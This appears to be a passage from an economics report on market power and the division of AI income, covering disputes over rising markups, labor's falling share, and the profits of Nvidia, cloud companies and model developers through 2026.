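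A high markup may only pay for overhead, as in the earlier example of a model whose sales just covered the cost of training it. De Loecker and colleagues found that overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs. But markups grew by more, and average profit after all costs, including capital, rose from about 1% of sales to 8%.

### The dispute over rising markups

Changing which costs count as variable can by itself raise a company's estimated markup. If the company in the example moves $10 million of support staff costs from "cost of goods sold" to "overhead", its variable costs fall to $50 million and its estimated markup rises from 1.42 to 1.7, even though its prices, output and profit don't change.

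Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, found that nearly all of the increase in the measured markup can be explained by how costs are classified. Companies reported a growing share of their operating costs as selling, general and administrative expenses, which include advertising and executive pay. When they counted these as variable costs too, the markup was essentially flat. Counting all of them probably goes too far, because some, such as the chief executive's pay, don't have to rise when a company produces more. But others do grow with sales, so it is also wrong to leave them all out.

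A more recent objection concerns which companies are in the data. In a comment with the same title as the original paper, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that De Loecker and colleagues' code dropped 27% of the available observations. De Loecker and colleagues did not mention this in their paper. Most of the missing observations were from companies that did not report overhead separately. These companies tended to have lower markups than the others, and the gap widened over time.

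With the missing observations restored, the average markup rises more slowly until 2008 and then rises sharply to about the level in the original study. Nearly all of the late increase comes from finance and insurance, and much of that is an accounting quirk. The data count a lender's interest income as sales, but its cost of goods sold usually excludes the interest it pays. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, went from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup was slightly under 1.30 in the mid-1980s and only about 1.35 in 2016.

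De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that a few small drug companies with large costs and almost no sales had distorted the new estimates. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire drug industry and got nearly the same result. They argue that De Loecker and colleagues removed only the drug companies with low markups and kept those with high ones. Even without the disputed companies, Benkard and colleagues find only half of the original increase, according to himaginary (2025), in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, a Japanese economics blog's summary of the exchange.

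The larger sample has its own weakness, because a company that doesn't report overhead separately may include it in the cost of goods sold, which would make its markup look too low. Benkard and colleagues' own regressions are consistent with this, since the same company tends to show higher production costs in years when it reports no overhead. They see no sign that the observations without reported overhead are of poor quality, but restoring them may replace one bias with another.

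De Loecker and Eeckhout, the original authors, still maintain in their survey *The Macroeconomics of Market Power* that markups, profit rates and stock market values have all risen since 1980. I would not rely on the jump from 1.21 to 1.61, but the evidence that sales shifted toward companies with high markups is much stronger, because Benkard and colleagues find it too. In their sample, the average company's markup fell, but the shift in sales was large enough to raise the overall markup.

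Markups may be even harder to interpret for companies that depend on data. Eeckhout and Veldkamp's *Data and Market Power* shows in a simple model that a growing stock of data can change a company's measured markup without changing its power over prices.

### Pure profit as a residual

Another approach avoids markups and asks what is left of a company's income after it has paid for labor and capital. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, illustrates it with a company that owns an office and 100 laptops:

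| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Income created | | $500,000 |
| Pay and benefits | | −$360,000 |
| Cost of using the office | 5% of $880,000 | −$44,000 |
| Cost of using the laptops | 41% of $70,000 | −$28,700 |
| **Pure profit** | | **$67,300** |

The percentages are rental costs of the kind calculated earlier for AI chips. The rate for the laptops is much higher because they lose value quickly. Pure profit makes up 13.5% of the income the company creates, and the cost of capital makes up 14.5%.

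Barkai did the same for all US corporations outside finance, after also subtracting taxes on production. Between 1984 and 2014, the cost of capital fell from 32% of their income to 25% and labor's share also fell, while pure profit rose from −5.6% to 7.9%. The increase in pure profit was worth about $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 per employee.

Companies spent 49 cents on capital for every dollar of labor costs in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. If machines had simply replaced workers, that ratio should have risen. Barkai concludes that weaker competition, rather than automation, reduced labor's share. He also finds that labor's share fell more in industries where a few companies gained a larger part of sales.

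But the result depends heavily on the return that investors require. Barkai estimates this return from the interest rates companies pay on debt and from the yield on government bonds plus a constant 5% for the risk of owning shares. As interest rates fell, his estimate of the yearly cost of using a dollar of capital fell from 18.9 cents to 13.3. If that cost had stayed at 18.9 cents and companies had owned the same capital, the cost of capital in 2014 would have been about 35.5% of income instead of 25%. Pure profit would then have been about −2.6% of income, up only 3 points since 1984 instead of 13.5.

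### Income that no measured input explains

Karabarbounis and Neiman call the residual "factorless income" because it may not be profit. It could instead come from capital that statisticians fail to count, or from investors requiring a higher return than the standard formula assumes.

In "Accounting for Factorless Income", Karabarbounis and Neiman doubt that the income left after subtracting labor costs and the estimated cost of capital is mostly profit, because it rises so consistently when real interest rates fall and shrinks when they rise. Studies that start in the 1980s also begin when this leftover share was unusually low and real interest rates were very high. Even if all of it is counted as profit, profit's share of income in recent years was still below its level in the 1960s and 1970s.

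Missing capital would make profit look too high because nobody subtracts the cost of using it. Suppose Barkai's company also owns $200,000 of software and know-how that its accounts leave out. Using these assets costs 25% of their value a year, and the company spent $40,000 of this year's payroll on building more. Counting that work as investment raises income by $40,000, to $540,000, but counting the assets raises capital costs by $50,000. Pure profit therefore falls by $10,000, to $57,300, or 10.6% of income.

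US statistics count software and, since 2013, research as investment, but they still leave out much of what companies spend on brands and organization. Barkai tested many assumptions about this missing capital, and none explained the whole increase in pure profit. Some explained most of it, but only if the missing capital in 2014 was worth much more than all the buildings, equipment, software and research in the official figures. Karabarbounis and Neiman find missing capital a plausible explanation for recent decades. But to explain the whole residual before 1970, it would have had to make up nearly 60% of the entire capital stock, at a time when companies presumably had much less software and know-how than today.

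They consider a higher required return the most promising explanation. It gives a fairly stable picture of the economy, with the cost of capital moving between just over 10% and just over 5% over half a century. But they admit they cannot explain why the cost of capital has differed so much from the return on government bonds. Barkai's reply to the general argument for a higher required return is that most studies find the extra return on shares has been constant or falling since the 1980s.

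The same problem will arise with AI. If a data center earns 20% a year, some of that return may compensate its owners for the risk that its chips become obsolete sooner than expected. And if nobody counts a trained model as capital, the income that repays its training cost will look like pure profit.

### Large firms and labor's share

Labor's share of income can fall even if it rises at every company. Suppose workers receive 70% of the income at one company and 40% at another of equal size, so their overall share is 55%. If customers then move to the second company until it creates 80% of the combined income, labor's overall share falls to 46%. Even if workers' share also rose by two percentage points at each company, their overall share would still fall to 48%.

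Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that this is roughly what happened in US manufacturing. They used census data on individual companies to divide up the fall in payroll's share of income between 1982 and 2012:

| Source of the change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average change at surviving companies | −2.9 |
| Shift among surviving companies toward those with lower payroll shares | −13.2 |
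| Companies that closed | −5.1 |
| New companies | +5.2 |
| **Total** | **−16.1** |

In their model, a company's labor share equals labor's output elasticity divided by the markup. If the elasticity is 0.7, workers receive 70% of income at a markup of 1 and 50% at a markup of 1.4. The most productive companies can charge less than their rivals and still earn a higher markup, so they tend to be large and have low labor shares.

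Tougher competition can therefore reduce labor's share. If the internet makes prices easier to compare, every company may have to lower its markup, but customers also move to the most productive companies, which still have the highest markups. This matches Benkard and colleagues' finding that markups fell within companies while sales moved to those with high markups. Autor and colleagues also point out that productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, and that Europe had similar trends despite stricter competition policy.

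Barkai sees the same link between concentration and labor's share as a sign of weaker competition. Both explanations may be partly right. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey could reproduce the US data only with changes in both technology and market structure (*Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*, 2021). They estimate that people were 9% worse off in 2016 than they would have been under 1980 conditions.

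Outside manufacturing, the evidence is weaker, and Autor and colleagues could measure payroll only as a share of sales. Sales shifted toward companies with low payroll shares in all six sectors they studied. But payroll's overall share hardly changed in wholesale and services, fell by less than a percentage point in retail, and rose by more than three percentage points in finance.

The link between concentration and a falling labor share was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries as elsewhere. Software is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so a large company can spread the cost over more customers. AI models have the same cost structure, which could favor large developers even if they compete fiercely.

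### Profits in the personal-computer industry

In the 1990s and 2000s, most personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows on an Intel processor. Dozens of companies, such as Dell, Compaq and Gateway, assembled them. Computing got dramatically cheaper, but the companies' annual reports show that profits differed greatly between the layers:

| Company | Cost of goods sold as a share of revenue, around 2000 | Operating margin, around 2000 | Operating margin, 2005 |
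|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 48% | 37% |
| Intel | 40% | 33% | 31% |
| Dell | 79% | 9% | 8% |

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of production, research, sales and administration. Dell was one of the most successful PC makers, but Hewlett-Packard's PC business had a margin of only 2% to 3% in 2005, and IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo that year after a string of losses.

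A low margin does not always mean a low return. Dell often collected money from customers before it paid its suppliers, so it needed very little capital and earned a high return on it. Intel spent billions of dollars on factories, and its operating margin still had to cover the return investors required on them. But Dell's success came from being more efficient than other PC makers, so the owners of its rivals gained little from it.

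PC makers had little power over prices because they all bought the same main parts. A customer who switched from Compaq to Dell could keep the same programs and files. Leaving Windows was much harder. Most programs ran only on Windows because developers wrote for the system with the most users. A US judge found in 1999 that this gave Microsoft a monopoly in PC operating systems.

Intel had similar protection because Windows programs needed a processor that ran the same instructions as Intel's, and few other companies had both the legal right and the ability to make one. When its main rival, AMD, caught up in the mid-2000s, Intel's operating margin fell to about 16% in 2006.

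High fixed costs alone did not protect Intel's profits from memory chips. Intel began as a maker of these chips, which required expensive factories and advanced engineering. But chips from different companies were interchangeable, and Intel left the business in the mid-1980s after Japanese companies undercut its prices.

Market power determined which companies got rich from computers, but even those companies' profits were a small share of total income. Microsoft and Intel together had operating income of about $21 billion around 2000, roughly 0.2% of US GDP, and they earned much of it abroad.

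It may be harder to see who profits from AI than who profited from PCs. A PC buyer could look up separate prices for the processor and for Windows. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the price of an AI model's output reflects the whole supply chain, from chips to software. A fall in that price does not show which layer's margin has fallen.

### Labor's share in 2026

Labor's share of US income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Fortune article *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026). Corporate profit margins reached a record "14.9% of GDP". A margin is normally a share of sales, so this figure is presumably total corporate profits divided by GDP. It includes the ordinary return on shareholders' money as well as pure profit.

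Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that the productivity gains behind these records largely predate the AI boom. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and tighter cost control, including less hiring after the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mainly increased concentration.

That is one economist's judgment rather than a measurement, but the timing supports it. In Eden and Gaggl's data, labor's share had already fallen 6.5 points by 2013. Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of US labor productivity growth, and about half of its acceleration after 2017, to making and using software. Much of that software was unrelated to today's AI models.

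The income of AI's owners is also too small to explain most of the decline. By the earlier estimates, it was 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP in 2025, before subtracting the chips' depreciation. Even if all of it had come out of wages, it would have lowered labor's share of GDP by less than one percentage point. This income has probably grown a lot in 2026, but most of the fall in labor's share came before AI produced any significant income.

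AI could still have reduced labor's share in ways these estimates miss. Suppose a bank pays $1 million for AI that replaces $10 million of wages. The AI's owners receive only $1 million, and the bank's shareholders keep the other $9 million until competition forces the bank to lower its prices. Nobody has measured how much of the record profits came from savings like these.

Most of the direct effect may also be yet to come. Roytburg cites an estimate that US net imports of large computers, a category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion this summer, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. An imported server adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, because it is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. Its earnings in later years will count as capital income.

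## When chips and data centers earn more than their cost

The companies that bought those imported servers will earn an ordinary return if rents just cover their costs, and more if computing is scarce. Chip makers can also earn more than an ordinary return by selling chips for far more than they cost to produce. Both groups earned more than an ordinary return in 2026, and chip makers seem to have gained more.

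### Who profits from a $30,000 chip

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. It spent about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue on production and 8 cents on research, sales and administration. At those rates, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,600 to produce and earns Nvidia an operating profit of about $20,000. Because Nvidia pays other companies to manufacture its chips, it needs little capital of its own, so most of the $20,000 is probably pure profit.

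The buyer earns less. If the chip loses 40% of its value each year, as in the earlier example, a 10% return on its remaining value is $3,000 in the first year, $1,800 in the second and about $7,500 over the chip's life.

Nvidia's markup also raises the price of computing, because it charges about four times what its chips cost to make. If competition forced it to charge only twice the production cost, the chip would sell for about $15,000, and the annual rental cost in the earlier example would fall from $15,000 to $7,500. Compute's gross share of income could therefore halve without lowering compute owners' rate of return.

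At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia would earn about $310 billion a year, or about 1% of US GDP, though much of it comes from sales abroad. Microsoft and Intel together earned about 0.2% of US GDP around 2000.

### Why a fixed supply of compute may earn nothing

Scarcity rent depends on whether people want more computing than existing machines can deliver. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows this with two versions of an economy in which technology keeps improving.

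In one version, producers combine a fixed stock of compute with other resources, and compute always receives 35% of what people spend on the product. People want only 100 units of the product. As technology improves, producers need fewer of the other resources to make those 100 units, so total spending falls, and compute's income falls in proportion. Each doubling of productivity cuts that income by about two-thirds. Over the simulation, it drops from 64.28 to almost zero.

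In the other version, compute puts a hard limit on output, and demand exceeds it. Buyers bid up the price until demand matches capacity, and compute owners keep the difference between the price and the other costs of production. Their income rises from 445.50 to 606.53.

Suppose data centers can do 100 jobs a day, buyers will pay $10 a job for all 100, and the other costs are $4 a job. Compute owners earn $600 a day. If the other costs fall to $1 a job, they earn $900. Then the owners double their capacity to 200 jobs a day. If buyers want only 150 jobs even at $1 each, competition pushes the price down to $1 and the owners earn nothing. But if buyers would take all 200 jobs at $7 each, the owners earn $1,200.

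Adding capacity can therefore increase total scarcity rent if lower prices raise demand enough. As discussed earlier, the same condition determines whether cheaper compute earns a larger share of income.

In the version where capacity is the limit, a person who owns an additional 1% of all compute can afford about 0.3% more of the economy's other scarce goods, such as land. In the version where compute's income vanishes, owning more compute gives them practically nothing.

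Song's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, and in his model nobody responds to high rents by building more data centers. In reality, scarcity rent can last only if something stops construction from catching up with demand.

### Rental prices through November 2026

Demand exceeded capacity in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis bases its figures on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. It also arranges some rentals, which gives it direct knowledge of prices but an interest in the market.

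H100 rents rose, although most observers had expected them to fall because Nvidia was already selling much more efficient chips. Over a full year of use, the increase raises an owner's revenue per chip from about $14,900 to $20,600. Electricity and staff cost about the same as before, so the owner keeps nearly all of the extra $5,700.

Prices seem to have risen further since then. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertisements. An estimate of owners' income based on advertised prices would therefore be almost 30% too high.

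Rental prices rose faster for newer chips. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 went from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in spring 2026. His figures imply that the price of the older H200 rose by about 55% over the same weeks. By late November, the B200's "implied" price was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These sources may measure prices differently, so the B200's price may not have quadrupled in nine months.

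The oldest chips got cheaper even during the shortage. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks advertised prices from 75 providers and compares October 2024 with November 2026:

| Year of the chip's release | Median hourly price, October 2024 | Median hourly price, November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

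The top row overstates the increase because the group came to include expensive chips that went on sale after October 2024, such as Nvidia's B300. The bottom row is more informative for owners. Demand was strong enough to keep H100s valuable, but not chips from before 2020.

Korinek and McKelvey's method holds each chip's rent constant, so it would miss these increases. But the average rent rises much more slowly than the market price because most capacity is under contract. AI developers typically rent their largest clusters for four or five years. If a fifth of all capacity came up for renewal in a year and its rent rose by 40%, the average rent would rise by only 8%.

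Customers with old contracts receive the scarcity rent on the remaining capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 50-megawatt data center can run about 24,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. A developer with an old contract for that many chips, at $1 per chip-hour below today's price, would save about $210 million a year.

### The margins of Nvidia, TSMC and memory makers

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, hardly changed as its sales more than tripled. The older figures come from results Nvidia published in 2025.

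| Quarter ending in October | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | 62% |
| 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | 63% |
| 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | 67% |

Nvidia's gross margin was similar in 2025, when cloud companies still had chips to spare and competed for customers, and during the 2026 shortage. This suggests that its profits come more from lasting market power than from the shortage. Kerravala (2026) argues in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's advantage comes from the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips rather than from the chips themselves.

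Memory makers' profits depend much more on shortages. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 24% of revenue in 2023 and an operating profit of 47% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. SK Hynix and Samsung together supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of DRAM would be four to five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Rival makers' memory chips are close substitutes, so prices could fall just as sharply once new factories open.

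TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, has had steadier profits, with a gross margin of 54% in 2023 and 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025. It has few rivals in making chips this advanced, so its profits, like Nvidia's, probably come more from market power than from a temporary shortage.

Some of Nvidia's income is now moving to its suppliers. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If its prices and product mix stayed the same, that margin would mean production costs had risen by about 13%. Nvidia may not absorb the increase for long. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

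Expensive memory can also help companies that already own AI servers. In early 2026, server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centers because the expected returns had become too low. This made existing servers scarcer, so their owners could charge more, while new entrants had to pay more for equipment.

### What cloud companies earn

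SemiAnalysis puts the annual return on most large data center projects with long contracts in the "teens". If investors could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk, a 15% return would include five percentage points of extra income. But some or all of that may compensate investors for risk, since AI developers could fail to pay, and contracts could run out before the chips have paid for themselves.

Profit margins vary widely among cloud companies. In the third quarter of 2025, CoreWeave had an operating margin of about 4%, and interest payments left it with a loss. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of about 35%, but that includes storage, databases and other services that have little to do with AI.

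These profits depend heavily on how long companies assume their chips will last. Suppose a chip and its share of a server cost $36,000, earn $16,000 a year in rent and cost $3,000 a year to run:

| Service life | Yearly depreciation | Reported yearly profit | Actual annual return if the chip earns the same rent throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12,000 | $1,000 | 4% |
| 6 years | $6,000 | $7,000 | 28% |

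In their 2025 accounts, Alphabet and CoreWeave assumed that servers last six years, and Meta assumed five and a half. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, estimates that AI chips are useful for only one to three years. If he is right, cloud companies are spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, and much of the profit they report isn't real.

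The evidence from 2026 favors a longer useful life for chips, at least while demand is strong. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and in early 2026 some customers were renewing their contracts at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier. New H100s still cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a post by Spheron, which rents out chips. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, credits software updates for extending the life of the company's chips, though she has an obvious interest in saying so.

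But a shortage can make old chips look more durable than they are. An H100 uses more electricity per calculation than newer chips, so it is worth running when customers will rent anything available but may not be if rents fall.

### What could end the shortage

More efficient AI models have the same effect as additional data centers, because each chip can do more work. By the earlier estimates, US computing capacity has roughly tripled each year, and better models have increased the number of answers from the same amount of computing about 12-fold a year. Together, these would increase potential output about 36-fold a year. With potential output growing that fast, rents rise only if demand for AI's output grows even faster.

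If demand grew only 20-fold, 44% of the capacity would be idle at the old price. These numbers are very rough, partly because perhaps half of all computing goes into developing models rather than answering questions. But they show how a glut could develop even while AI use was growing very quickly.

SemiAnalysis expects rents to keep rising because it believes AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so customers would pay much more before cutting back. This is probably true of the most valuable uses, but rent depends on the least valuable use that still gets computing time, and many of the less valuable uses may be worth little more than they cost today.

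The shortage may also lead to a glut. SemiAnalysis points out that cloud companies order more hardware early when they expect prices to rise, which pushes prices up further. Some of those orders reflect fear of missing out rather than customers' needs, and the machines will still arrive if demand slows. Investors seem to expect something like this, since shares of several specialist cloud companies fell sharply in October even though rents were high.

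Rival chips would reduce Nvidia's income before they reduced compute owners' income. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and AMD sells chips to anyone. Suppose Google can make a chip for $12,000 that does the same work as Nvidia's $30,000 one. As long as computing is scarce, Google can rent the chip out at the market price and keep the $18,000 it saved. Once computing is plentiful, cloud companies would compete on price and pass most of the saving on to customers. Owners of Nvidia chips would then lose money, because they would be competing with chips that cost less than half as much.

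However, rivals also need memory and advanced manufacturing, and Nvidia has reserved large amounts of both. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, more than three years of its current production costs. Kress said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. These commitments make it harder for rivals to expand, but they would be very expensive for Nvidia if demand collapsed.

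A shortage of electricity could prolong scarcity rent. Power is only about 5% of the cost of AI computing, but chips are useless without it. If a region can't connect new data centers to the grid, the owners of those already connected can charge more for computing. They may have to share the gain with their landlords and power suppliers. SemiAnalysis reports that prices for data center space and gas turbines have also jumped.

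### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls can raise compute owners' income in one country and lower it in another. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

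If the rule works, computing power will become scarcer in China, and anyone who already owns advanced chips there can charge more. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

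The rule should lower rents outside China because it removes some customers. The effect is probably small for now because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Nvidia forecasts record revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January, while assuming no sales of data center computing chips to China. Losing Chinese customers would lower rents much more in a glut.

Nvidia may already be passing some of the restrictions on to its customers. The Chinese news item *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (DoNews, 2026) reports that Nvidia now requires at least 51% of the service under new overseas cloud contracts to go to non-Chinese customers. An AI model wrote the item, so the claim needs a better source.

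Export controls can also leave chip makers with goods they cannot sell. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US restricted a chip Nvidia had designed for China.

### Railways, electricity and telecoms

Owners of earlier infrastructure often failed to profit from it, even when they had little competition. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, describes three examples from the United States:

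| Infrastructure | What happened to investors and owners | How long it lasted | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Many went bankrupt after a financial crisis in 1873. Three decades later, two-thirds of the track was in the hands of just seven groups. | Track from the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s | Farmers, who could sell to distant markets |
| Electricity | Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors over $2 billion | 40 to 50 years for power plants | Manufacturers, who reorganized factories around electric motors |
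| Telecoms | WorldCom and many smaller companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s | Much of the fiber from the 1990s is still in use | Internet companies and their customers |

According to Kshirsagar, the owners of railroads, power companies and communications networks could not capture more of the gains for three reasons. They charged for tons, kilowatt-hours or bandwidth rather than for a share of their customers' profits, and regulators eventually limited many of those charges. They knew little about which customers were doing well. They also could not easily enter their customers' businesses, such as farming for a railroad or car manufacturing for a power company.

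He thinks AI may be different on all three counts. No regulator caps the price of AI services. Companies such as Microsoft and Google can see which uses of their models are growing, and they already sell software that competes with their customers' products. If these advantages let them earn enough to pay for their data centers, there may be no bust, but the gains will be much more concentrated than in the past.

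This argument is stronger for companies that sell AI models and applications than for companies that only rent out machines. SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers often rent their largest clusters as bare hardware and run their own software on it, so the hardware's owner learns little about the final customers. Unregulated prices also do not guarantee high profits. Many US railroads failed long before railroad regulation became effective, which took almost two decades after 1887. In the 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber than anyone needed, and the price of long-distance capacity collapsed without regulators forcing it down.

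Kshirsagar also worries that chips won't last long enough to benefit the public after a bust. Internet companies could use cheap fiber for decades, but he expects two-year-old H100s to be comparatively worthless if AI spending crashes in 2027.

Short chip lives would also shorten a glut. Suppose there is 30% more capacity than customers need and owners stop buying. If a quarter of the chips go out of service each year, the excess is gone in about a year. If a railroad network had the same excess and only 2.5% of it wore out each year, the excess would last about a decade unless demand grew. Short-lived chips would therefore give AI users less time with cheap computing, and rents would recover sooner for the owners who survived.

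A bust would leave some durable assets behind, such as data center buildings, cooling systems and connections to the power grid. New owners could buy these cheaply and start with lower costs. But they would still have to buy new chips at whatever price Nvidia or its rivals were charging by then.

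## Are AI models becoming a commodity?

A model is a commodity when buyers switch freely between it and its rivals, and competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it. In that case, the model's owner keeps almost nothing, and the gains go to customers and chip owners. By late 2026, many buyers were switching often, but Anthropic, the model owner with the most detailed public accounts, was still charging much more than its models cost to run. It spent the difference on new models, staff and other expenses.

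### Why pricing at running cost leaves training unpaid

A developer pays to train a model only once, no matter how many answers the model produces. The company in the earlier example had to sell 50 billion answers at three cents each, two cents above running cost, to recover its $1 billion. Suppose a rival releases an equally good model after only 20 billion answers, and the price falls to one cent. The company has recovered $400 million and will never recover the other $600 million. It will keep selling, because one cent covers the cost of each answer and the training money is gone either way.

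Prices can therefore fall to the cost of running the models even if every developer loses money. But they are unlikely to stay there while models keep improving, because a developer that expects to sell at that price has no commercial reason to train another model. Either some developers drop out and the rest can charge more, or someone with a different motive pays for training. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, gave away its Llama models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have also released models for anyone to use.

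The length of a developer's lead matters as much as its markup. If a model that cost $1 billion earns $200 million a month above its running cost, its owner needs five months to recover the $1 billion before an equally good and much cheaper rival arrives.

### How quickly rivals catch up

New competitors have arrived quickly. Demirer and colleagues counted 253 models on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 651 in December, while the number of developers rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the new developers released open-source (often called open-weight) models. Only ten developers kept their models closed, and that number did not change after April.

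The market for open-source models resembles a commodity market. In late 2025, at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 such models. Weighted by use, 10.5% of prices for open-source models changed in a typical week, compared with 0.9% for closed models. The developer usually earns nothing when another company sells access to its open-source model, so the revenue goes to the seller and the owner of the chips. But sellers still charge quite different prices for the same model, partly because some run it much faster.

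Open-source models have generally followed the best closed ones within months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the average lag was about three months. One reason for the short lag is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a better one. The leader pays to work out how to produce good answers, and its rivals learn from those answers for much less. The Business Times article mentioned earlier describes chip controls and a crackdown on distillation as threats to Chinese developers. If either works, the lag will grow, and the leading American companies will have more time to recover their training costs.

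Demirer and colleagues found that the lead has also changed hands more often since the spring of 2024, mostly by smaller margins. Before then, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led for about a year.

In autumn 2026, the lead in the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, changed hands within weeks. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that Google had taken first place with a model that only selected users could try. By November 17, when Artificial Analysis published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. It ranked third overall, but *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* found that it did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at roughly half the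 cost per task.

Customers on OpenRouter follow these changes closely. Anthropic's share of use peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google overtook it in the middle of the year with just above 40%. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with a new coding model. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February.

### What buyers pay extra for

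Customers probably switch models more easily on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because they reach all its models through a single connection and many of them are startups. Demirer and colleagues also looked at businesses that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those businesses still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. They seem to try alternatives without dividing their work among them. However, Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, so these data are weak evidence about customers' loyalty to any one developer.

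When Anthropic released a new version of its Sonnet model, most of the new version's use came from older versions of Sonnet rather than from rivals. Nor have open-source models taken over, despite their much lower prices. According to Demirer and colleagues, their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction says that it stayed below 30% throughout, which contradicts these figures.)

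Test scores may miss some of what customers care about, such as reliability, privacy and support. Small differences in quality can also be worth a lot. Suppose a coding task costs $1 with a cheap model and $10 with the best one. If the cheap model makes mistakes that take an engineer paid $100 an hour 15 minutes to fix, the total cost is $26. Someone translating a restaurant menu loses much less from a mistake and will choose the cheap model.

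Prices on OpenRouter fit this pattern. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings and only $0.17 for translation. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators the least capable. Most customers did not need the best model for most of their work. Even at the 90th percentile of use, the model scored about 0.6, while the best available model scored more than 0.7.

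The market may therefore split, with AI for simple work becoming a commodity while AI for difficult work stays expensive. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which customers with low-value uses switch to cheap open-source AI and those with high-value uses stay with a premium seller. In this market, the premium seller does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who are the most tempted to leave.

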